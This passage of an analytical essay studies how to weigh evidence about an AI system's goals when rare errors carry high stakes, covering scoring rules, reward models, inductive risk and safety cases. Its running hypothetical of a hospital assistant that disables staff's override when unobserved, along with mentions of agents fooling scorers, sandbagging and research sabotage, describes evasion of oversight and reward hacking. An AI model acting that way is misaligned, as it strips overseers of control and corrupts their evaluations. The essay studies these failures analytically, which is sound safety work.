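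Training records could help settle this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. If training had repeatedly rewarded the agents for fooling a scorer, the hypothesis that they want high scores would have been likely before anyone read the agents' messages. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

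## Can errors be weighted by consequence without distorting the inference?

An evaluator could make a test reflect the stakes by multiplying each error in the log by the harm it did, so that a botched password reset counts once and each removal of the override counts a million times. Statisticians who evaluate economic forecasts have studied the same idea, because they care more about crashes than about ordinary quarters, and they found that it rewards false predictions. Evaluators can avoid this fault by attaching weights to situations instead of acts, but the weighting then has less effect than one might expect.

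### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* gives a forecaster a penalty that depends on the probabilities she stated and on what happened. The rule is *proper* if she minimizes her expected penalty by stating the probabilities she believes. Log loss is proper. Suppose she thinks a patient has a 90% chance of recovering. Her expected penalty under log loss is 0.47 bits if she says 90%, 0.68 bits if she says 99%, and one bit if she says 50%.

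Many plausible scoring rules are improper, meaning that they can reward a forecaster for reporting a probability she doesn't believe. Suppose the penalty is one minus the probability she gave to what happened, and she believes an event is 90% likely. Her expected penalty is 0.18 if she says 90% but 0.10 if she says 100%, so she does best by claiming to be certain. Similarly, if an evaluator uses an improper rule to choose between hypotheses about a system's goals, a false hypothesis can score better than the true one however long the log is.

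Multiplying errors by the harm they did makes log loss improper. Suppose that in a certain kind of situation an assistant has a probability of 0.001 of doing something dangerous, and the evaluator multiplies the log loss by 1,000 whenever it does. A hypothesis that gives the dangerous act a probability q has an expected penalty of

1,000 × 0.001 × (−log2 q) + 0.999 × (−log2(1 − q))

The weight cancels the rarity of the dangerous act, so the two terms count almost equally and the expected penalty is lowest when q is about 0.5. The expected penalty per decision is about 10 bits for the true hypothesis, with q at 0.001, and 2 bits for the hypothesis that the assistant tosses a coin. With a weight of a million, the dangerous act would have a probability of 99.9% under the winning hypothesis.

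The weight always multiplies the odds in this way. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the general formula, in which the best report is the true probability times the weight, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. It credits the formula to *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011). An evaluator who fitted q to the log could undo the distortion by dividing the odds by the weight. But that doesn't help when the evaluator only has to choose between rival hypotheses whose predicted probabilities are already fixed.

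The distortion disappears if the evaluator sets the weight based on the situation, before seeing what the assistant does. Suppose every decision where the assistant could do the dangerous thing has a weight of 1,000, whether or not the assistant does it. Both terms of the expected penalty are then 1,000 times larger, and the best q is still 0.001. In the hospital, the evaluator would give the same weight to every occasion when the assistant could remove the override unobserved, including those when it leaves the override alone.

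Staff reviewing an incident can easily end up weighting decisions by outcome instead of by situation. If they mark a decision as high-stakes only after the assistant has removed the override, they give only ordinary weight to the occasions when it could have removed the override but didn't. To avoid this, they have to decide which situations are high-stakes without looking at how they turned out.

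### The forecaster's dilemma

In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. A court later convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, but Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Lerch and colleagues use the case to illustrate what they call the *forecaster's dilemma*. If people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, a forecaster's best strategy is to always predict one.

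They demonstrate the effect with 10,000 simulated observations, each drawn at random from a bell curve whose centre changes from case to case. A "perfect" forecaster knows the centre every time. An "extremist" knows it too but always adds 2.5, a large error when most observations lie between −2 and 2. Across all observations, the perfect forecaster's average log loss is 1.22 and the extremist's is 5.90. Across the largest 5%, the perfect forecaster's is 2.30 and the extremist's is only 1.88, so anyone who looked only at those observations would judge the extremist the better forecaster.

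Real forecasts behave similarly. Lerch and colleagues compared models of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model whose parameters could change over time did better overall than a simpler one with fixed parameters, but the simpler model did better in the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth or the highest inflation. When judged on the high-inflation quarters alone, all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes no sense as a finding about the models.

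The dilemma is worst when events are hard to predict. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster scores best even on the extreme cases if the centre of the curve determines most of the outcome. This does not hold for yes-or-no events. If we score only the cases where the assistant removes the override, no hypothesis can score better than the hypothesis that it always does.

Sorting cases by the forecast does not distort the inference. An evaluator can collect all the decisions for which a hypothesis predicted a 1% chance that the assistant would remove the override, and check whether the assistant removed it in about 1% of them.

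### Can a score emphasise dangerous outcomes?

Evaluators may still want a score that concentrates on dangerous acts. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008), in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails*, consider a bank that cares mainly about large losses. One forecast says that daily returns follow a normal bell curve. The other uses a curve with the same average and spread but more probability in the extremes. If the score counts only losses more than about 2.5 standard deviations from the average, the second forecast scores better even if the normal curve is true, because it gives every such loss more probability.

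*Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails* (Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk, 2011), the published version of the 2008 draft, offers two remedies. The *conditional likelihood* score uses only the cases in the region of interest and measures how well a forecast spread its probability within that region. For the hospital, it could be used to score predictions of which harmful act the assistant would choose, but not predictions of how often the assistant does harm. The *censored likelihood* score also counts the cases outside the region, but only as having fallen outside. In the draft's simulations, the censored score did better in every case because it uses more of the information. It also ranks the perfect forecaster first in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, with a penalty of 0.16 compared with 2.2 for the extremist.

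Censoring can reverse a verdict without exaggerating any probability. Suppose an assistant makes 100,000 decisions and does something dangerous in 100 of them. Under Hypothesis A, the chance of a dangerous act is one in a million; under Hypothesis B, it is one in a thousand. A is slightly better at predicting which harmless act the assistant will choose, which lowers its log loss by 0.01 bits per harmless decision. By ordinary log loss, A wins by about 150 bits. The censored score counts dangerous acts as before but treats all harmless acts as one outcome. A therefore loses the 1,000 bits it gained by predicting which harmless act would occur, and B wins by about 850.

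Gneiting and Ranjan found another way to emphasise a region while keeping the score proper. Their score compares the forecast probability of falling below each of a series of thresholds with what happened. In the hospital example, the evaluator could use each hypothesis to calculate the probability that a decision does more than one unit of harm, more than 1,000 and more than 100,000. The penalty at each threshold is the squared difference between that probability and the result (1 if the harm exceeded the threshold, 0 if it did not). The evaluator can make the penalty at the highest threshold count a thousand times as much as the penalty at the lowest. The true probability still gives the lowest expected penalty at each threshold, because the evaluator sets the weights in advance and applies the same weight whether or not the harm exceeds the threshold.

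### When do the weights change anything?

If data is unlimited and the hypothesis class contains the true hypothesis, weighting situations differently does not change which hypothesis scores best. The true hypothesis has the best expected score in every situation, so it also has the best weighted total for any positive weights.

Usable hypotheses are usually simpler than the truth, and when they are, the weights determine which decisions the chosen hypothesis predicts poorly. In the earlier example of 990 routine decisions and ten rare ones, Hypothesis B beat Hypothesis A by half a bit despite predicting the rare decisions poorly. If each rare decision has a weight of 10, A's total is 109 bits and B's is about 550, so A is now favored.

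Large weights can also make a simple hypothesis predict ordinary decisions badly. Suppose each hypothesis must give the hospital assistant a single error rate for all its decisions. Without weights, the rate that best fits the log is 1%. If each of the five decisions at C has a weight of a million, the best rate is 84%, which is closer to what the assistant does at C but far too high for password resets. A hypothesis with separate rates for C and for ordinary work fits both, and no weights would change either rate. So if the best answer changes a lot with the weights, the hypotheses are probably too simple for the system.

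This problem arises when AI developers train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People choose between pairs of answers, a second network called a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. As training continues, the chatbot's answers become less like those that people judged. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even unlimited judgments of the earlier kind of answer can't fix this. The reward model generally can't represent human preferences exactly, so the best fit to the earlier answers is not the best fit to the new ones.

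Their remedy uses the same correction as importance sampling, weighting each pair of answers by how much more likely the current chatbot is to produce it than the original one was. This is a situation weight because it depends on the two answers and not on which one the person preferred, since the probability of the preference cancels out of their formula. In experiments with summaries and chatbot conversations, the reweighted reward model led to better chatbots than standard training did.

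But the weights make the estimates less stable. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest weight, while more data reduces it only by roughly the square root of the sample size. A largest weight of 1,000 may therefore require a million times as much data for the same guarantee. They mention ways to soften the weights, such as raising them to a power below one, which give steadier estimates but no longer correct the bias fully. In the hospital log, weights of a million at C would reduce the million decisions to an effective sample size of about seven, using a common formula that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights.

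### Why a weighted score is not evidence

Log loss measures how well a hypothesis about a system's goals predicts its behavior, and the difference in log loss between two hypotheses determines how far the record should shift the odds between them. If the weight on each error is fixed by the situation, weighted log loss still measures how well a hypothesis predicts, but the difference between two hypotheses no longer gives the correct shift in the odds.

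Suppose C arises once and the assistant removes the override. At a 1% error rate, this is 6.6 bits of evidence for the conditional hypothesis, which is not enough to offset its 20-bit clause, so the odds are still about 10,600 to 1 against it. If the evaluator gives the decision a weight of 1,000 and reads the result as evidence, the 6.6 bits become 6,600 and the conditional hypothesis seems certain. A thousand independent removals would justify that confidence, but the evaluator has observed only one.

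The same error can produce false reassurance. If the assistant leaves the override alone on its one opportunity, that observation provides 6.6 bits of evidence for the plain hypothesis. A weight of 1,000 would make it look like a thousand clean tests, even though raising the stakes of a decision doesn't make one observation of it more informative.

The Boltzmann model produced huge numbers because the plain hypothesis itself included a low probability of a removal. If that probability is right, the bits are real evidence. A weight that the evaluator adds afterwards is not part of either hypothesis.

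Lerch and colleagues relate the point to a theorem that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. When one of two fully specified hypotheses is true, comparing their unweighted likelihoods is the most powerful test, meaning that no other test with the same rate of false alarms detects the truth more often. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, tests based on weighted scores generally had no advantage over those based on plain log loss, and were much weaker when the score concentrated on very extreme outcomes.

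They also tried cases in which neither forecast was exactly true, so the theorem did not apply. Weighting the scores helped in one case and hurt in another. When the region of interest was so extreme that it contained no observations, the forecast that gave the region less probability scored better, whether or not it was right. Likewise, a log with no removals will favour the hypothesis that makes removal least likely, however much weight the evaluator gives to removals. The later working paper *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* reaches a more favourable conclusion about weighted scores. It extends censoring to many other scoring rules and argues that the resulting tests are more powerful because of the information censoring retains. Even so, changing the scoring rule cannot provide observations of a condition that never arose.

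### Choosing a hypothesis for one question

An evaluator who mainly wants to know what the assistant will do at C could choose the hypothesis that best answers that question. The *focused information criterion* (FIC), which Gerda Claeskens and Nils Lid Hjort developed in 2003, selects statistical models in this way. Claeskens and Hjort (2026), in *Focused Information Criteria*, explain that the user first names the quantity of interest, called the *focus*. For each model, the method then estimates

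expected squared error = bias² + variance

where the bias is how far the model's estimate of the focus is off on average, and the variance is how much that estimate would scatter from one sample to another. A simple model tends to have more bias and less variance. The FIC picks the model with the smallest total. Since a noisy estimate of the bias looks too large once it is squared, the method first subtracts the expected excess.

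In their main example, the data come from 691 people in Wisconsin with type 1 diabetes, of whom 134 developed a serious form of eye disease. Five optional risk factors give 32 possible models. The *Akaike information criterion* (AIC), a standard method that adds a penalty for each parameter to the total log loss, chooses pulse rate and protein in the urine for everyone. The FIC gives different answers for different patients. The focus was the risk for men with a high pulse rate and a high body-mass index. For those with neither swelling at the back of the eye nor protein in the urine, the best model used only body-mass index and put the risk at 13%. For those with the swelling but no protein, it used a measure of blood sugar instead and put the risk at 55%. The AIC's choice was best for the men with protein in their urine. (All 32 models also included how long the patient had had diabetes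 and whether the swelling was present.)

Suppose an evaluator at the hospital wants to estimate how often the assistant removes the override at C, which has arisen five times. A simple model applies the overall error rate of 1% to C, while a more detailed one uses only the five occasions. If the true rate at C were 10%, the simple model would be off by nine percentage points and the detailed one typically by 13, because five occasions are so few. The simple model would then give the better estimate even though it is wrong. If the true rate were 50%, the simple model would be off by 49 points and the detailed one typically by 22. The assistant removed the override all five times, which suggests a rate far above 50%, so the evaluator should use the detailed model, whatever share of the total log loss C accounts for.

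The criterion can also handle several focuses at once, each with its own "weight of importance", as Claeskens and Hjort call it. One particular set of weights makes the method agree with the AIC in large samples. In linear regression, those weights give equal importance to the prediction for every case in the data, which is frequency-weighted evaluation. Using the AIC therefore already involves a judgement that every recorded case matters equally, and the FIC lets the user replace that judgement.

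Choosing a model for one focus doesn't show that the model is true, and Claeskens and Hjort don't claim that it does. To estimate the bias of the simpler models, the method also needs a broad model that is roughly right, so, like MEG, it can't find an exception that none of its candidates can express.

### Small errors in a reward, large losses in its use

A reward model can be accurate on average and still lead to very bad behaviour, because training favours the answers that the model scores highest. *Regret* is the difference between the true reward a system could have achieved and the true reward it gets. Suppose a chatbot has a million equally likely answers, and the reward model scores all but one correctly. Those answers have a true reward of 0, while the remaining one has a true reward of −20 but is scored +20. The average error is only 0.00004, yet training would push the chatbot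 towards the one harmful answer.

A standard form of training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the learned reward and β is the *temperature*, and then rescales. At a temperature of 1, the bad answer becomes 485 million times more likely relative to the others, and the chatbot gives it 99.8% of the time. The regret is about 20. At a temperature of 2, the chatbot gives the bad answer only about 2% of the time. (This β works in the opposite direction from the one in the Boltzmann model.)

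Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse this mathematically for a simple kind of neural network. They conclude that a small prediction error on the original distribution of answers does not by itself guarantee that training will produce a good policy. They also derive a range of temperatures that balances the gain from pursuing the reward against the errors that pursuing it amplifies. To make the reward model accurate on the answers the chatbot will give after training, they fit it by giving each answer a weight that grows exponentially with its reward.

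In the idealised version of their method, the weight depends on the noisy reward that was observed, which makes it an outcome weight. This weighting does little harm in their setting because the noise is the same everywhere. A sufficiently flexible model would overestimate every reward by the same amount, so the chatbot's choices would not change. In the more practical version, the weights come from a preliminary reward model, whose mistakes narrow the range of usable temperatures. Stakes weights for the hospital would have a similar weakness, because someone has to estimate the stakes before knowing what the assistant will do.

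The staff could also change how often C arises by relying on a hypothesis. If the plain hypothesis predicts the log so well that they stop watching the assistant, "nobody is watching" is no longer rare. An error that occurred five times in a million decisions could then occur thousands of times, even though neither the assistant nor the hypothesis has changed.

A stricter approach is to train a system for the worst situation instead of the average one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies systems that learn a substitute for the intended goal because the two agreed in most of their training. In practice, training finds a policy that is optimal only to within some small margin. If the situations that separate the two goals are rare enough, a policy with the wrong goal loses less than this margin on average, so maximising the average permits it. The paper proves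 that a policy that comes close to minimising the largest expected regret must avoid the wrong goal. For example, if a wrong choice at C loses one unit and C makes up five decisions in a million, the average loss is 0.000005, well within a margin of 0.001, but the worst-case loss is the full unit. However, the worst case covers only the situations that training can present, so the guarantee would not extend to an override that the assistant first meets in the hospital.

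## Should stakes change what we believe about a system's goals, or only what we do?

The hospital's staff can take the *separation view*, which keeps belief and action apart. They first estimate how probable each goal hypothesis is, ignoring the harm involved, and then multiply the probabilities by the harm to decide what to do.

Suppose the assistant is new and the rare condition C has not yet arisen, so the conditional hypothesis, with its 20-bit clause, has a probability of about one in a million. If it is true, the assistant will do about 5,000,000 units of harm a year by removing the staff's override. The expected harm is

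5,000,000 × 2^−20 ≈ 4.8 units a year

or about as much trouble as five botched password resets. A precaution that would prevent the removals is worth buying at 3 units a year, but not at 10,000. If the removals were ten times as harmful, the staff should be willing to pay ten times as much, but the probability would still be one in a million. (The assistant's own stakes, by contrast, do belong in the probability.)

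Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, uses the name "Bayes criterion" for this way of choosing and illustrates it with a frozen lake. Someone who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and who would enjoy skating as much as he would hate a soaking, should skate. The criterion can also favour acting when success is unlikely. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates admits that inquiry may never lead to knowledge but wants to inquire anyway. Jeffrey points out that this is rational even if the chance of success is one in a thousand, provided knowledge is valuable enough.

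The 4.8 units are only part of the expected harm at C. The plain hypothesis allows for a 1% error rate everywhere, so it predicts an accidental removal about once in twenty years, or an average of 50,000 units of harm a year. A precaution that stops every removal is therefore well worth 10,000 units after all, and the staff can see this without knowing which hypothesis is true. They do need to know which is true when a precaution would work under only one of them. If the assistant had to enter the command three times, accidents would cause only about 5 units of harm a year, as long as its slips are independent. This would not stop an assistant that meant to remove the override, because it would enter the command all three times.

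### Does accepting a hypothesis require a value judgement?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot leave the harm from errors for others to consider. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, he argued, and since evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but could be less sure that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had thought about the question in those terms. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of being wrong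 in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

Jeffrey drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. If the evidence required depends on how serious a mistake would be, nobody can accept a hypothesis once and for all, because the seriousness depends on what people use the hypothesis for. Suppose tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. That probability may be high enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine. Adopting the strictest standard for everyone doesn't help, since it would be wrong for the monkeys. Jeffrey concludes that scientists should state the probability and let the physician and the vet each decide whether to use the vaccine.

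If a newsletter's office installs the hospital's assistant and a removal there does only 100 units of harm, the office and the hospital can still use the same probability of one in a million. But the office's expected harm is 0.0005 units a year, which would not justify even the cheapest precaution.

Rudner had anticipated this answer. He wrote that to determine that a hypothesis has probability p is to accept another hypothesis, that the probability is p, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others. A person can be 90% confident of rain without first accepting a statement about her own confidence, so assigning a probability need not involve the value judgement Rudner described.

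A value judgment is harder to avoid when someone has to publish a number. The one-in-a-million figure is based on the clause taking 20 bits. In a different language the clause took 40 bits, which made the probability one in a trillion, and a guess about training made it one in a hundred. An evaluator who publishes only one of these figures has decided that readers don't need the others. Jeffrey conceded that his view presupposes a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that the difficulties with such a theory might be fatal to his view. He also admitted that his view looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

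The philosopher Isaac Levi looked for a position between the two in his 1960 essay *Must the scientist make value judgements?*, which argues that scientists can accept hypotheses without letting their own values decide which ones. Audi (1982), in *Philosophy Of Science On The Moral Neutrality Of Scientific Acceptance*, takes Levi's central criticism of Rudner to be that accepting a hypothesis does not mean choosing to act on it. In Audi's discussion of the drug example, a scientist may accept that the drug is harmless and still oppose its general use until there have been more tests, although he would take it himself if his life depended on it. Likewise, the hospital's staff could accept the plain hypothesis as the best account of the log and still refuse to give the assistant access to the override.

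Audi also mentions the *lottery paradox*, a difficulty for anyone who accepts whatever is probable enough. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Someone who accepts everything that is at least 99.9% probable will accept that each ticket will lose, while also believing that one of them will win. An evaluator could make the same mistake about an assistant's goals by dismissing a million possible exceptions one at a time, because each has only a one-in-a-million chance of being real, and concluding that the assistant has none.

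Rudner was right that how sure we need to be depends on the harm. But the harm can determine how much evidence to collect without changing what the evidence shows. Suppose one assistant in a hundred trained this way has the exception, and each convincing staging of C costs the staff 100 units. The first staging has about a 1% chance of exposing the exception, which would save 5,000,000 units in a year, so it is worth about 50,000. If the assistant passes, the exception becomes about a hundred times less likely, and a second staging is worth about 500 units. A third is worth about 5, so the staff should stop after two. In the newsletter's office, even the first is worth only about 5 units, so the staff there should not stage C at all. The staff in the two workplaces are right to demand different amounts of evidence, but they would draw the same conclusion from the same results.

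### Choices made before there is a probability

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that value judgements enter earlier, in the many uncertain choices scientists make on the way to a result, and that the people who use the result never hear about most of these choices. Her examples come from research on whether dioxins, a class of toxic pollutants, cause cancer.

In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Pathologists reclassified the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the paper industry's request, and the three counts differed. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 count settled disagreements by majority vote. Counting every borderline slide as harmless makes dioxin look safer than it may be, which can lead to lax regulation,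 while counting them all as cancer makes it look more dangerous, and industry may pay for unnecessary rules. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have solved the problem, because the livers showed other recognisable damage at the higher doses.

Scientists also had to decide what happens at low doses. Each group had only 50 rats, too few to detect one extra cancer in every hundred animals. Some scientists inferred that dioxin has no effect below a certain dose, and others inferred that the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears. Countries that assumed a safe dose have set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not.

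The hospital's log could contain borderline entries too. Suppose that at C the assistant changes the override's settings during maintenance and restores them an hour later. Whoever labels the log must decide whether this counts as a removal. Labelling it a removal multiplies the odds on the conditional hypothesis by 99, and labelling it harmless divides them by 99, so the choice of label changes the odds by a factor of almost 10,000.

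A defender of the separation view can reply that nobody has to pick a label. If such an entry is nine times as likely to follow a real removal as a harmless repair, it provides about 3 bits of evidence for the conditional hypothesis, and the staff can use that evidence without settling what happened. Toxicologists could likewise give some probability to each theory about low doses. This answer is good when the doubtful cases are few enough to list. But somebody still has to choose which doubts to list and when to stop checking, and it makes sense to check more carefully where a mistake would do more harm.

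Douglas argues that values bear on these choices only through the consequences of being wrong, and that wanting a claim to be true is not evidence for it. An evaluator who adjusts a probability to be cautious therefore needs to tell the people who will use it, or they may count the harm twice. If the evaluator reports one in a thousand instead of one in a million, and the hospital then multiplies by the harm, it gets an expected harm of 5,000 units instead of 4.8 and pays for protection it doesn't need.

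### Is "this system is aligned" a report or a licence?

"This system is aligned" can mean that the system very probably has the goals its developers intended, or that it is now acceptable to use. The first is a claim about the system, while the second depends on what the system will be used for.

AI developers often move from a belief about a system to a decision about what to do with it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes how laboratories score a model's answers to hostile prompts, compare the scores with those of earlier versions or with a threshold, and present the outcome as evidence that the model is safe enough to deploy. It argues that these tests are informative, but that researchers should work out which claims they establish.

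*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives two examples of inferring a model's safety by comparing it with other models. In one, a language model does at least as well on safety benchmarks as two earlier versions that people have used safely for over a year, so the developer infers that it is safe too. In the other, a new model matches ChatGPT and Gemini, and the developer considers it "safe and acceptable". Both inferences depend on the tests resembling the model's later use. Calling a model "acceptable" is also a judgement about what it may do. If the earlier versions only answered questions, their good record is evidence that the new one is acceptable for answering questions, but much weaker evidence that it should control a hospital's servers, where the same error rate could do far more harm.

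Jeffrey would have evaluators replace the sentence with a probability and let each user decide. Rudner would let them keep it if they set the standard of evidence by the harm a mistake would do. Jeffrey's version is better for a system with many users, because a verdict that suits the newsletter's office may be reckless at the hospital. But many readers of a safety report want a recommendation. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but maintains that scientists who give advice can't avoid value judgements, partly because of how they have to communicate their results. For example, an evaluator who has to describe a risk as "low" or "high" must decide how small a probability counts as low.

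Some philosophers think stakes affect what a person knows, a view called *pragmatic encroachment*. Fantl and McGrath, in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, discuss a well-known pair of cases by Keith DeRose. In the first, a man remembers that his bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, so he says he knows it will be open tomorrow and doesn't join Friday's long queue. In the second, an important cheque will bounce unless he deposits his pay before Monday. His memory is just as good, but now he says he doesn't know and had better make sure. DeRose thinks the higher stakes change only what the man means by "know", while Fantl and McGrath think they can change whether he knows.

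If Fantl and McGrath are right, the staff might know that the assistant will order the right printer paper but not know that it will leave the override alone, even with equally good evidence for both. But this gives the staff no reason to change the probabilities. Fantl and McGrath point out that a die does not become less likely to land on six when someone offers you a large bet on it. Their example is a good reason to side with them against Jason Stanley, who holds that higher stakes can lower the probability as well as take away the knowledge.

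### When is good average behaviour enough?

An evaluator can ignore rare deviations and look only at the average when no small number of decisions matters much. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called such uses *low-stakes* in 2021. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) states his condition formally. In its notation, ρ is the most that any single decision can gain or lose, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on what has happened. Their product, ρk, is roughly the most damage the system can do before retraining corrects it. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

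The average is enough in such a setting because developers can afford to learn from mistakes. When circumstances change, the system may behave badly for a while, but the developers retrain it on the new cases and lose little in the meantime. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, would be at most some constant times ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. (Mathematicians can prove such limits for simpler kinds of learning, but for neural networks they are only a reasonable expectation.)

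Suppose the hospital's assistant handles nothing more serious than password resets, so ρ is 1 unit, and the developers retrain it about every hour, or every 100 decisions, so k is 100. Then ρk is 100 units, which makes this a low-stakes setting if a year's work is worth a million units. If the assistant can also remove the override, ρ is a million units and ρk is 100 million. The assistant would be unlikely to get 100 chances to remove the override in an hour, but a single removal would cancel the value of a year's work.

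Buhl and colleagues use the condition in a sketch of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Their system does research inside an AI company and might try to sabotage that research. One copy answers questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in a datacentre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back a report. The developers then reset the datacentre. They train the system through *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides between them. The safety case is meant to show that the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, called ε, and that an error rate of ε can't lead to an unacceptable outcome. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make this argument convincingly, partly because nobody knows how to rule out that a system is deliberately holding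 back during training.

At the hospital, a low error rate does not prevent unacceptable outcomes. The assistant removes the staff's power to override it in only five of a million decisions, which would satisfy any ε that developers could realistically establish, but those five decisions do nearly all the harm. Retraining may not help either, because an assistant that has removed this power may also be able to prevent the staff from retraining it.

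Some harm also cannot be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later. Methods that learn by trying every kind of behaviour are therefore unsuitable for a surgical robot. The paper proposes an agent that can ask a human mentor for help and apply what it learns to similar situations. Under standard assumptions, the agent does nearly as well as the mentor while needing less and less help. However, this method relies on the agent asking for help, which an assistant with a hidden goal would have no reason to do.

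*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts most AI research, which tries to improve average performance, with alignment research, which has to search for failures that occur at most once in a thousand cases. It compares the danger of relying on averages to that of launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, after engineers and managers had grown used to anomalies.

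Whether a setting is low-stakes depends partly on how people arrange it. If the hospital moves the override to separate hardware that the assistant can't reach, ρ drops sharply, although nobody has learned anything about the assistant's goals. The staff still need to be able to recognise bad decisions. Otherwise, many small harms can add up to a large one, and retraining on mistaken judgements will not correct them.

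### Does weighting by harm make every system suspect?

Anyone can add a catastrophic exception to any hypothesis about a system's goals. For example, someone could suggest that the assistant serves the hospital except on the third Tuesday of next March, when it will poison the water supply. The staff can't use logs to refute this before then. If they multiply the tiny probability of this hypothesis by the enormous harm, they seem to have a reason to distrust the assistant and every other piece of software in the building.

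A prior that penalises long clauses handles a single exception of this kind if the harm is limited, as the figure of 4.8 units shows. It fails if the harm has no limit, because very large numbers can be described very briefly. In a suitable language, adding "and a trillion times worse" might take only ten more bits, which would make the clause about a thousand times less probable but the harm a trillion times greater.

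The penalty is also less reassuring when there are many clauses. If 1,000 different 20-bit clauses would each lead to 5,000,000 units of harm, each adds only 4.8 units of expected harm, but together they add about 4,800. This is the lottery paradox again, so the staff should estimate the chance of *any* dangerous exception instead of dismissing exceptions one by one. But adding clauses can't increase the total without limit. The probabilities of all the rival hypotheses must add up to one, so the expected harm can't exceed the worst harm the system could do.

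In practice, the worst harm a system can do is limited by what it can reach. An assistant with no access to the water supply, and no way to get access, can't poison it, whatever its goals are. This reply to the objection holds as long as the limit doesn't depend on the system's good behaviour, as it would if the assistant could guess the password that kept it out. The reply is also less reassuring for very capable systems with wide access to the world, since the worst they could do may be very bad.

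Clauses that nobody has any reason to believe can reasonably be treated as cancelling out, since for every one in which the assistant does great harm next March, there is an equally short one in which it does great good. This reasoning doesn't work for the override. A hospital is easier to damage than to improve, so unsupervised control of its servers offers many more ways to do a million units of harm than a million units of good. Even if the good and the harm did balance, the staff would gain by reviewing what the assistant proposes, because they could allow the good actions and stop the bad ones.

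Evidence about training is more useful because it separates serious suspicions from idle ones. Training can give the staff a reason to expect an exception at C, but it would give them no reason to expect one on the third Tuesday of next March unless someone had planted a trigger. If the evidence suggests that one assistant in a hundred has the exception at C, the expected harm is 50,000 units a year, and the staff are right to be suspicious. Such a figure is hard to get. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* notes that alignment researchers have no base rates, no stable systems to measure and no manageable list of the ways a system could fail.

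Precautions also impose burdens, which limit how far suspicion should go. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that evaluators who respond to uncertainty with very conservative assumptions risk "crying wolf" and burdening AI companies for no good reason. Douglas similarly thinks it implausible to care about missed dangers but not at all about false alarms. A precaution that would prevent all the harm from the exception is worth taking when the probability of the exception is greater than the burden of the precaution divided by that harm. The table applies this rule to the hospital, treating each precaution as the only one available and leaving out accidental removals.

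| Precaution | Cost per year | Worth taking if the exception is more probable than |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the override's password from the assistant | 3 units | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Have a second person approve every change to the servers | 10,000 units | 1 in 500 |
| Stop using the assistant | 1,000,000 units | 1 in 5 |

At one in a million, the staff should protect the password and otherwise carry on. At one in a hundred, a second person's approval is also worth requiring. Giving up the assistant requires much stronger evidence, but one removal could provide it if the staff had made the assistant enter the command three times. Under the plain hypothesis, three independent slips have a probability of one in a million, which offsets the 20 bits of the clause and brings the odds to about even.

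The table also suggests that how small a chance we can ignore depends on the harm and on the effort needed to prevent it. A one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 5,000,000 units is worth 3 units of trouble to prevent. This qualifies Douglas's view that we can ignore the consequences of a mistake when its chance is extremely small, just as nobody worries about being hit by a meteorite.

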